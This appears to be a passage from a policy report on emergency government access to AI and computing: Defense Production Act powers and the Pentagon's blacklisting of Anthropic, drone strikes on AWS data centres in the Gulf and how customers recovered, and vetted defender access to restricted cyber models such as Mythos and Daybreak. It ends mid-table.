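A threat to use the Act can work even if the law is uncertain. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces who has studied the Act, as saying that the mere possibility of its use sometimes gives the government enough leverage. A company has to weigh the chance of losing in court against what it would give up by complying now. The threat failed in this case, although it may have encouraged other developers to settle.

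### Is a model without its limits a new product?

Rozenshtein's analysis depends on whether the Act lets the government force a company to provide a product it does not currently make, and whether Claude without Anthropic's limits would be such a product.

FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the broad view that the Defense Production Act can be used to make a company accept contracts for things it does not ordinarily produce. Baker objects that if Congress had intended this, it should have said so clearly in the law, and it did not. Recent Supreme Court decisions favour his reading. Under the major questions doctrine, judges are sceptical when the government claims a vast power from ambiguous wording, and the Court used the doctrine to strike down most of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs. The Commerce Department's own regulation also gives Baker some support,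 because it normally allows a supplier to refuse an order for something it does not supply. The government's best reply is that the Act is openly a law for directing the economy, so Congress clearly intended some compulsion.

The second question has no obvious answer. The government could argue that the contract is separate from the product, because deleting the two limits from the contract would not change the model's weights or abilities. Anthropic could reply that it sells a service that includes its usage policy, so no customer can buy Claude without the limits.

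Even if Claude without the limits is the same product, the priority power might not force Anthropic to supply it. A supplier may normally reject a rated order when the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic's usage policy is arguably one of those terms. The rule against imposing worse terms on rated orders does not clearly help the Pentagon, because it entitles the government only to equal treatment. The Commerce Department could direct Anthropic to accept the order anyway, or the government could turn to allocation, under which the president may distribute services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Charlie Bullock, another lawyer who has analysed how the Act applies to AI, thinks neither side has a sure case. Rozenshtein thinks the allocation wording is broad enough to favour the government on this point.

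The government's case would be weaker if it ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could argue that the Act defines services to include the development of critical technology. On the other side, Rozenshtein cites the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a judge in New York refused on the ground that Congress had chosen not to give the government such authority. The comparison is imperfect because the FBI was relying on the All Writs Act, which only fills gaps in court procedure, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly authorises compulsion. Forced retraining would also raise an unsettled question about free speech, because a court might treat a company's choices about how its model responds as expression.

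Much of this legal difficulty would disappear in a typical emergency. A civilian agency that needed Claude to repair water systems could accept the standard usage policy and ask only for priority. The case is harder when a developer considers an unreleased model too dangerous to share, because the government would have to argue that a model nobody outside the company has used is a product the company supplies. Rozenshtein and Bullock expect that Anthropic would have obeyed a formal order under protest, because disobeying would carry criminal penalties, and immediately asked a court to suspend it. A court can sometimes do that within days, so an agency could gain access quickly and lose it in the same week.

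### The supply-chain designation

When the Friday deadline passed, Hegseth publicly designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He issued the formal determination four days later, on March 3. The Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems, and defence contractors may not use it in their work for the department. Rozenshtein points out that the two approaches are hard to reconcile. An order under the Defense Production Act would have been based on Claude being essential to national defence, whereas the designation treats it as a danger to national defence.

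The Pentagon issued its designations under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that one designation was unlawful. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judge found the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI.

On September 25 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform national security tasks that the department considered necessary and permitted by contract. He accepted that the company acted with "noble intentions", but held that the definition of a supply-chain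 risk did not depend on its motives. Judge Neomi Rao joined him and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The panel delayed the effect of its ruling, and on October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief that 17 former national security officials filed in Anthropic's support a week later. They included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser. They argued that Hegseth had announced his conclusion before looking for reasons, although the law requires an agency to identify a specific threat and consider alternatives before it acts. They also warned that developers would avoid building safeguards into their models if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could get them blacklisted.

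On November 18, the government urged the D.C. Circuit to deny Anthropic a rehearing, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and Anthropic could still lose after a rehearing.

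The designation upheld in Washington does not bar Anthropic's products from the rest of the federal government, and even the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, has continued to use one of its models. But the designation has made the Pentagon's access less reliable. The former officials cite the department's continued interest in Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity skills, as an example of what it could lose because of the ban. If the next capability shock comes from an Anthropic model, the Pentagon will have to lift the ban or make an exception before most of its staff and contractors can use the model for defence work. An agency that has kept its contract and user accounts would avoid that delay.

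### Powers that keep expiring

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, and Congress missed the September 30, 2025 deadline. Haynes Boone's lawyers explained that contractors still had to fill existing rated orders, and that the protection against lawsuits remained because it does not expire. Agencies could not issue new rated contracts or add a rating to an unrated one. They could arguably still place new rated orders under umbrella contracts signed and rated before the lapse.

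That last possibility would be useful in an AI emergency. If the Department of Homeland Security had a rated umbrella contract with a cloud company before the attacks on the water utilities, with price and security terms already negotiated, it might be able to order GPU time even while the Act was not in force. Without such a contract, it would have to wait for Congress or rely on the company's goodwill.

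Congress later renewed the Act until September 30, 2026, and then extended it to December 11, 2026, through Section 2004 of H.R. 6500, a stopgap spending law printed in the Congressional Record (2026). The president signed the law on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026), so the Act did not lapse a second time that autumn. Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY '26* reports that in early December, Representative Joe Courtney predicted that negotiators would extend the stopgap funding into March 2027. Extending the funding would not renew the Act unless Congress included the renewal again.

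The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688) would renew the Act for longer, until September 30, 2031, but would also limit when the president can use Title I. At present he can use it whenever he considers it necessary or appropriate for national defence, subject to the additional finding for scarce materials. The bill would require a national emergency or natural disaster declared by the president, or a public health emergency determined by the health secretary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

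Under the bill, a pandemic like COVID-19 would qualify through the health secretary's decision. A sudden advance in AI hacking would qualify only if the president first declared a national emergency. He could do that quickly, but he would be publicly committing to treat the new model as a crisis. Hegseth could not have invoked Title I against Anthropic over a contract dispute alone.

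## Drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

On March 1, 2026, the second day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a drone hit a data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud company. By the next day, drones had also hit a second AWS site in the UAE and damaged one in Bahrain by striking nearby. A Reuters report carried by Nation Thailand, *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* (2026), called the UAE attack the first known case of military action disrupting a major American technology company's data centre.

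Customers lost servers, databases and stored files at once and needed replacements within days. No government had to compel Amazon to help them, because they already had accounts and contracts and the company had good reason to keep their business. Delays came mostly from the state of customers' own backups and, for some, from the law.

### How the failures spread

AWS groups its data centres into 39 regions, each serving a different part of the world. Every region has at least three availability zones, which are separate sites with one or more data centres each (Chan 2026, *Iran's revenge*). Because the sites are separate, a fire or power cut in one zone should leave the others running. The zones are within 100 kilometres of each other, so data can travel between them almost instantly.

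This layout makes automatic failover possible. Software detects that the servers in one zone have stopped responding and sends their work to copies in another. Many AWS services do this between zones, but customers usually have to set up and pay for failover to a different region themselves.

AWS kept a public log of the UAE outage. The first strike came at about 4:30 pm local time and started a fire. Firefighters cut the power to the site, including its generators. At first, failover worked as intended. AWS's main storage service continued normally, and customers who had spread their applications across the zones were unaffected. But other customers were looking for new servers in the two surviving zones. Four hours after its first notice, AWS warned that new machines might take longer than usual to start and that customers might have to use a different type of machine.

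At about ten the next morning, a second zone lost power. AWS could then not start new servers anywhere in the region, although existing ones in the third zone should have kept running. The storage service can survive the complete loss of one zone but not two, so it began to fail, along with a major database service and the tools customers use to manage their systems.

*War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) describes the strikes as simultaneous, but according to AWS's log, the two zones failed more than 17 hours apart. Any customer who moved from the first zone to the second on Sunday evening lost their servers twice.

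Cloud companies prepare for the loss of one zone but rarely two, because surviving the loss of two takes far more spare servers. Suppose an application needs 90 servers and runs 30 in each of three zones. To survive the loss of one zone, each zone needs 45 servers, so the customer needs 135 in total, or 50 percent more. To survive the loss of two, each zone needs all 90, so the customer needs 270, three times what the application uses.

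In Bahrain only one zone failed at first. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a third-party copy of AWS's posts, shows that AWS shifted most services to the other zones within hours. AWS also urged customers to copy their data out of Bahrain, and they had three weeks to do so before drone activity disrupted the region again on March 23. Amazon did not immediately say whether a drone had hit the site or landed nearby. MongoDB, a database company that runs on AWS, reported in its log *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that by April 1 its customers' databases in Bahrain had stopped working and could not be moved or restored.

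### From several hours to several months

AWS's forecasts for the UAE region grew steadily worse:

| Date | AWS's forecast |
|---|---|
| March 1 | Recovery in several hours |
| March 2 | At least a day |
| April 30 | Several months |
| September 15 | Data held only in one zone lost for good, work on the other two continuing |

Customers who believed the first forecast had good reason to wait, since moving to another region takes a lot of work and can lose recent data. Two days later, waiting was clearly the wrong choice, and AWS was strongly recommending that all customers with workloads in the Middle East move them to Europe, the United States or Asia Pacific.

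After March 3, AWS stopped posting updates and wrote to affected customers privately. w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) noted that the public status page still showed the March 3 message when the Bahrain region failed again three weeks later. AWS next posted publicly about the UAE on April 30, when it also announced that it had suspended billing there.

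In September, AWS gave up on recovering any data that existed only in Bahrain. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a second zone had failed there in April and the damage exceeded what AWS had designed the region to withstand. AWS promised to give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

### On-demand, reserved and interruptible capacity

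A customer who leaves a damaged region needs machines in another one. Cloud companies sell them on three kinds of terms.

| Type | What the customer gets | Main risk in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| On-demand | A machine when one is free, paid for by the hour or second | None may be free |
| Reserved | A set number of machines of one type, held in one place and paid for even when idle | The reservation is useless if that place fails |
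| Interruptible | Spare machines at a large discount | The company can take them back, at AWS normally with two minutes' notice |

Most customers who moved workloads out of the Gulf presumably used on-demand capacity, because few would have been paying for idle machines in Europe. Some contracts sold as "reserved" only fix a lower price in return for a long commitment, and do not hold any machine for the customer.

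A true reservation covers particular machines in a particular building. If the building burns down, the customer can expect the charges to stop, but has no right to the same number of machines in another region, such as Frankfurt. AWS would have to keep matching machines idle in other regions, and charge for them, to promise that. The customer has to compete with other buyers for machines in Frankfurt, and may first need AWS to raise its cap on how many machines of that type the customer can run there.

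An organisation that needs certainty can reserve capacity in two regions. At a hypothetical rate of $3 per GPU-hour, 100 GPUs cost $216,000 for a 30-day month, and a second set doubles the bill to $432,000. Like the chips in a government reserve, the second set can do less urgent work, such as training or testing models, until the first region fails.

Interruptible capacity serves as a reserve for the cloud company, which can reclaim these machines for displaced customers without breaking a contract. No public record shows whether AWS did this in March. CRN's *AWS Data Center 'Disrupted' By Drones In Middle East* (2026) reports only that the company had to reallocate resources to support displaced customers.

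### Why AI chips would have been harder to replace

No public source shows how AI workloads fared. AWS's list of disrupted services in the UAE includes Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models, and SageMaker, which they use to build and run their own. But AWS has not published how many AI chips it lost, how many customers were using them or how long they waited. The case is direct evidence about ordinary servers, and AI chips would probably have been a worse problem.

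One reason is that ordinary servers are plentiful and largely interchangeable. A payment app can run on many types of machine, so AWS could sensibly tell customers to pick another type when their usual one ran out. The UAE and Bahrain were only two of AWS's 39 regions, so the others could share the extra load. But AI chips were already scarce everywhere in 2026, and a region that takes in displaced customers may have none to spare.

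AI chips are also harder to substitute. Engineers often tune a large model for one type of chip with a certain amount of memory, and the model may need many of these chips on one fast network, so 20 free GPUs in each of five regions can't replace 100 linked ones. A developer that lost tens of thousands of chips might have to lease most of another company's data centre, as Anthropic did with SpaceX's Colossus 1.

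Users of a hosted model are in a better position. They can send their requests to Europe if Bedrock offers the same model there and the European servers have spare capacity. The extra distance adds a fraction of a second to an answer that may take several seconds.

A further difficulty with rebuilding on the original site is that American AI chips in the UAE depend on US export permission. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026) describes a rule from July 2026, four months after the strikes, that lets Amazon and seven other American companies equip their UAE data centres without a licence. The Emirati companies G42 and Core42 have the same exemption only until April 6, 2027. If a strike destroyed their chips after that date, they might need US approval before they could join the queue for new ones. Switching supplier would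 not avoid this requirement, because nearly all the chips come from Nvidia, and those from its American rivals AMD and Qualcomm need the same approvals.

### Who recovered quickly

The customers who suffered least already had working copies in another region. MongoDB told its users on March 2 that those with such copies might notice little or no disruption.

Several large consumer services went down but were back within days. Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery app used across the Gulf, went down and returned on Tuesday, March 3, according to International Business Times UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes* (2026). EnterpriseAM's *AWS signals its Mideast services aren't coming back online soon* also lists the delivery company Talabat, the payment firms Alaan and Hubpay and the trading app Sarwa as disrupted, and reports that services were recovering as they moved to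 AWS sites in Europe, the United States and Asia. EnterpriseAM's own website was also disrupted, and its staff moved it to a new region and restored the missing data by hand from computers in their office.

For customers without a live copy, the age and location of the last backup decided how much they lost. A backup in the same region as the original was little help once the whole region had failed. The developer of Manager, an accounting program, moved all his Bahrain customers to Europe after the March 23 disruption. He wrote in a forum thread, *Lost all transactions made on the 23.03.2026* (2026), that his backup outside the region was about 20 hours old, so customers had to re-enter that period's work. He would normally have waited for AWS to recover, but if he had done so this time, they would probably have lost everything stored in Bahrain.

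Companies that resell cloud services passed the shortage on to their own customers. ClickHouse, another database company, lost about a third of its servers in the UAE and for a time could not create new ones there.

Amazon said in September that most UAE customers had re-established their operations elsewhere. It published no numbers, and it has an interest in playing down the harm.

The AWS strikes may have caused the outage at Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, which restored its mobile app after 48 hours. The bank did not give a cause, according to The National's *UAE banks and financial companies operating normally, central bank says* (2026).

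### Laws that keep data in the country

Data-residency laws require organisations to store certain information, often financial or medical records, inside national borders. They give regulators and courts control over the data, but they also rule out the most obvious response when local data centres are damaged, which is to move the data abroad. Christian writes that affected customers could not legally do this and had to endure the outage.

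Policybazaar UAE, an insurance marketplace, hosted everything on AWS. Its chief executive, Neeraj Gupta, said its entire operation failed for a couple of days. He said it was 60 to 70 percent restored on March 6 (Business Recorder, *India's Policybazaar UAE unit expects full recovery within 48 hours after AWS*, 2026). The company wanted to move its data abroad temporarily, but the UAE's central bank required insurance data to stay in the country, and the company and the bank were still discussing an exception.

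Christian's account is too bleak for the UAE's financial companies, because the central bank allowed exceptions to its rule fairly quickly. By March 10 it had given banks short-term permission to move some data offshore, according to Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026), which found no similar step elsewhere in the Gulf. The rule itself stayed in force, and Unlock Blockchain, citing bank executives, reports that each bank had to apply separately to keep its disaster-recovery systems abroad.

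A nine-day wait for approval is short by regulatory standards but very long for a payment system. A bank could avoid most of the delay by getting conditional approval in advance, along with permission to keep an encrypted copy of its data abroad. The copy matters more than the approval, because a bank can't move its data if the only version has been lost.

For AI, the same laws apply mainly to the data users send to a model. A hospital can usually store its scan-reading model in another country in advance, because the model's files need not include patient records. But each new scan is patient data, so the hospital may need permission to send it abroad even if chips are available there.

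Using a second cloud provider inside the country would satisfy the law but would not protect against an enemy that attacks several providers. In late March, Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of 18 companies as potential targets, including American technology giants and G42, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). The UAE is considering splitting a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus, led by G42, into a network of data centres across the country. The network would be harder to destroy in one attack, but every site would still be within range of Iranian drones.

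## Giving cyber defenders early access to restricted models

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company withheld it from the public and gave access to about 50 organisations, most of them makers of widely used software, so that they could fix their products before attackers obtained a similar tool. OpenAI had started a programme for cyber defenders in February and greatly expanded it a week after Anthropic's announcement.

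Both companies provide vetted access, meaning the developer or a government checks an organisation before it can use a restricted model. Because the model is already running and the developer is willing to share it, most of the delay comes from deciding whom to trust. Some companies had Mythos Preview weeks before the public knew it existed, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency began testing a Mythos model only in September.

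### What Mythos Preview could do

An exploit is a working attack that uses a flaw in a program. Earlier Claude models were much better at finding flaws than at writing exploits for them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6 on flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In a separate test on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 took control of none.

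The model also found flaws that people and automated tools had missed for years. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. A 16-year-old flaw in the video program FFmpeg was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. When Anthropic engineers without security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight, they had a complete exploit the next morning.

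Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which benefits if customers think its model is exceptional, but some outside tests support it. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. While testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

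*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names the model's skill at building complete attacks as one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting it. Such attacks are hard to filter because defenders and attackers make many of the same requests. For example, a security team often needs a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real. On June 2 Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no developer had safeguards both strong and precise enough for a public release. A week later it accepted imprecise safeguards and released Fable 5, a public version of the model. Fable 5 passes risky requests to a weaker model, and Anthropic admitted that this would also block some legitimate security work.

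Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for hacking. Carlini and colleagues attribute its hacking skill to general progress in coding and reasoning, so other developers' models could reach the same level. In June Anthropic estimated that this would take 6 to 12 months. If test scores carry over to real attacks, open-weight models were about half a year behind, which gave defenders a head start of that length.

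### The first 50 organisations

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the programme of that name, lists eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic chose the members, though open-source maintainers could apply through a separate scheme.

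Starting with software makers was sensible because fixing a flaw at the source protects everyone who uses the program. If Microsoft repairs Windows, a hospital only has to install the update. But the hospital cannot use the model to check software it wrote itself or to see whether its network is set up safely.

Members could use Mythos Preview directly through Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where many presumably already had accounts. Amazon offered it from the first day, but only to organisations on an approved list and only from its Northern Virginia region, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). Amazon's customers therefore had no other region to switch to if that one failed.

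Anthropic promised up to $100 million in prepaid credits for model use and gave $4 million in cash to open-source security groups. After the credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) of input and $125 per million tokens of output.

Anthropic published the first results on May 22 in a progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity, and most partners had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before.

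Outsiders cannot check the total, because publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objects in his post *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic is asking people to trust it. The best available check comes from a separate search of open-source code. Six outside firms, helped in a few cases by Anthropic, examined 1,752 reported flaws that the model had rated serious, and confirmed that 90.6 percent were real and 62.4 percent were serious. If the partners' 10,000 findings were unchecked and equally accurate, about 6,000 would be serious. Some partners had probably checked their findings already, so the true number could be higher.

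### How much code the credits could scan

If the model only read code and wrote nothing, $100 million at $25 per million tokens would buy 4 trillion tokens. A real scan also has to write notes, tests and reports. Suppose the model writes one token for every ten it reads:

- Reading 10 million tokens costs 10 × $25 = $250.
- Writing 1 million tokens costs $125.
- Together they cost $375, so $100 million pays for about 267,000 such batches, or 2.67 trillion tokens read.

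Assuming roughly ten tokens per line of code, the model could read 267 billion lines, though most would be repeat readings of the same lines. In the tests by Carlini and colleagues, each run of the model focused on a different file, identified a possible flaw and then ran the program to check it. Their search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. A search of FFmpeg took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000.

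The credits would therefore pay for about 5,000 searches the size of the OpenBSD one, or 100 for each of the first 50 members. A large company could examine its most important programs with that many, though perhaps not everything it runs. The OpenBSD search produced several dozen findings, so each finding cost less than $1,000. If the other searches were equally productive, the credits would yield more than 100,000 findings, which someone would have to check and repair. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the current model at the lower price of $8 and $40, so the same money would now buy about three times as many tokens.

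### The White House objects to 70 more members

In late April Anthropic proposed adding about 70 organisations, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The Wall Street Journal reported on April 29 that the White House opposed the plan. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* gives two reasons: more users would raise the risk of misuse, and Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve them without slowing the government's own use.

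An incident on the day Anthropic announced the restricted release supported the first reason. A small group in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview without permission, and the details were still unclear about three weeks later. Vetting controls which organisations receive an account, but it cannot stop a member's staff or contractors from losing control of one, and every new member increases the number of people who could do so.

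The second reason was the government's own need for the model, which the National Security Agency was already using despite the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, and other officials believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. Anthropic had signed new supply deals, but the capacity would take time to arrive.

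Anthropic disagreed. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying, "Compute is not a constraint." Judging by the credits, the company was probably right about total demand. The $100 million in credits averages $2 million for each of 50 members, so 120 members would use $240 million at the same rate. Even if they used it all within three months, that would equal about 8 percent of the roughly $3 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on compute and infrastructure in the first quarter of 2026. The officials could still have been right about busy periods. A large software company might spend far more than its credits, and a model that is usually fast enough can slow down when many users start big scans at once.

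The reports give no legal basis for the government's objection. The government may not have needed one, because Anthropic was trying to repair relations with Washington after the Pentagon blacklisted it, and the White House was considering an order that would let agencies work around the ban. The effect was similar to allocation under the Defense Production Act, but without a formal finding or published rules.

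On June 2, nearly five weeks after the objection became public, Anthropic announced about 150 new members, more than twice as many as it had first proposed. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) mentions several weeks of work with the government and others but does not explain what had changed. The new members came from more than 15 countries and from industries largely missing from the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect over 100 million people. The new members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they could start. Anthropic declined to name them, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

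### OpenAI's wider programme

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a few organisations. On April 14 it announced an extension to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues for identity checks and objective criteria because no company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI still decides who qualifies, but an unknown researcher can apply without first attracting the company's attention.

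OpenAI could be more open because it was restricting less. Anyone could use its main models with their normal safeguards, and approved users got fewer refusals. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, so organisations outside Glasswing could not use it even for harmless work. The gap narrowed in June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 and OpenAI restricted a new model more tightly than usual. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, OpenAI at first offered its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations that the US government had approved.

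OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak and offers two tiers. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on general models for everyday defence, such as reviewing code and analysing malicious software. Daybreak Red adds models trained for cybersecurity and is meant for teams that carry out authorised attacks on their own or their clients' systems. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of how often models comply with advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5 percent of the requests with its usual safeguards and 2 percent with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95 percent. A security team that needs to test its defences with realistic attacks would therefore gain almost nothing from Blue.

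By September, Daybreak had 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, ten times Glasswing's membership after the June expansion. A workspace is a group account, so the number of separate organisations may be lower. That month OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access and support over six months, with priority for water and electricity suppliers, local governments, community banks and others with small security budgets.

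OpenAI has also supplied access during an emergency. After attacks on American water systems, it offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, access to Daybreak and technical help. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that state and utility teams used this support to check code and settings, and to write and test repairs, while the water kept running. The announcement does not include how many utilities took part or how long they waited for access.

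### Who can get access now

Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's approach on October 6, when it opened Mythos models to applicants through an expanded Cyber Verification Program. Glasswing's members are moving to the program's top tier. Both companies now let individuals apply for their basic tiers and reserve riskier abilities for organisations.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Basic tier | Defense Access | Daybreak Blue |
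| Higher tiers, organisations only | Red Team Access and Specialized Access | Daybreak Red, with separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |
| Specialist models in the basic tier | Mythos, with some safeguards | None |
| Target time for a decision | Two days for Defense, two weeks for Red Team, none for Specialized | None in its public guide |
| List price per million tokens read and written | $8 and $40 (Mythos 5.2) | $12.50 and $75 (GPT-5.6 Cyber) |

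Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), an individual applying for Defense Access shows a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its registration details, describes its security work and confirms that it uses secure logins. A company applying for Red Team Access must also prove that it does red-team work professionally, for example with accredited testers or a past test report, and may give access to at most 75 people. Specialized Access, with a limit of 25 people, is for testing systems such as power grids and the networks that transfer money between banks. Anthropic reviews those applications in depth with the US government.

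In the earlier example of a water utility, vetting took ten days. A real utility could qualify for Defense Access in about two days, if Anthropic meets its target. If it uses Mythos through a cloud company, it waits about five more working days, for a total of roughly nine calendar days. Red Team reviews already take more than two weeks because of high demand, and the queue would probably grow in a crisis, when many organisations apply at once.

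An approved applicant can still lose access. Anthropic may withdraw access at its sole discretion when it sees activity that breaks its rules. In June, a US export-control order shut off Mythos 5 even for members in good standing. OpenAI states that a commercial contract does not guarantee access to Daybreak. A hospital or bank that wants certainty would need approval from both companies.

Defenders can also use the model through products that don't let them instruct it. Since August, large business customers have been able to run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, which scans code they own and lists flaws with suggested repairs. Other security companies are building the model into their own products, as they do with OpenAI's. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that this lowers the risk because the user cannot ask the model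 to write an attack. This kind of access probably suits small organisations best, since their supplier can handle the vetting and they need fewer experts of their own.

### Europe's five-month wait

Organisations outside the first group spent the spring asking to join, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes two months of behind-the-scenes lobbying for Mythos Preview. JPMorganChase had access from the start, but European banks and their supervisors did not. The European Central Bank, euro-area finance ministers and several EU governments demanded access after learning that the model had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments use. The Next Web points out that no European institution could see the findings.

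By May, the European Commission, the EU's executive, had tried for weeks to get access to Anthropic's most advanced cyber model without success, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. On May 11, Politico reported that OpenAI was in talks to give the Commission access to its own new model. Commission officials met Anthropic in San Francisco at the end of May, and that weekend the company agreed to give access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Financial Times reported that NATO also received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

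ENISA could not start using Anthropic's model at once. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that the EU first had to set up a secure way to use it, and the two sides were still negotiating terms in early June. The export-control order then interrupted access to Mythos 5 for everyone. In September, ENISA was testing Mythos 5 alongside OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, but Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* says the agency did not have it.

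| Organisation | Time from the April 7 announcement |
|---|---|
| Some launch partners | Already using the model for several weeks |
| National Security Agency | About three weeks at most |
| The 150 organisations added in June | Eight weeks to be admitted, plus security checks |
| ENISA | About five months |

ENISA waited about two months for an offer from Anthropic, then about three more for the first tests. A quicker decision by Anthropic would have removed only the first two months. A government that expects to need a restricted model could shorten the time between offer and testing by setting up a secure system, approving staff and drafting terms of use in advance.

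OpenAI reached agreements with governments faster than Anthropic did. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) lists partnerships under Trusted Access for Cyber with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions including ENISA, all agreed by June 22, within about a month. It is unclear how soon each partner began real work. OpenAI's models were less restricted, so there was less to negotiate, and it had a commercial reason to be accommodating while Anthropic hesitated. Competition between developers may be the best protection for a government that one of them turns down, provided their models are about equally good.

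### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

By late May, Anthropic was arguing that the main difficulty in cybersecurity had moved from finding flaws to checking, reporting and repairing them. OpenAI wrote much the same a month later. If they are right, giving the model to more organisations would lengthen the list of unrepaired flaws but add little safety.

The open-source results support them. For each flaw, a person has to reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is, write a report and send it to the program's maintainers, who then have to design and test a repair. A serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Coopersmith's post *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) copied the company's public count to a security mailing list in May, and Anthropic (2026)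 updated the count in November.

| Date | Flaws reported to open-source projects | Known to be patched |
|---|---|---|
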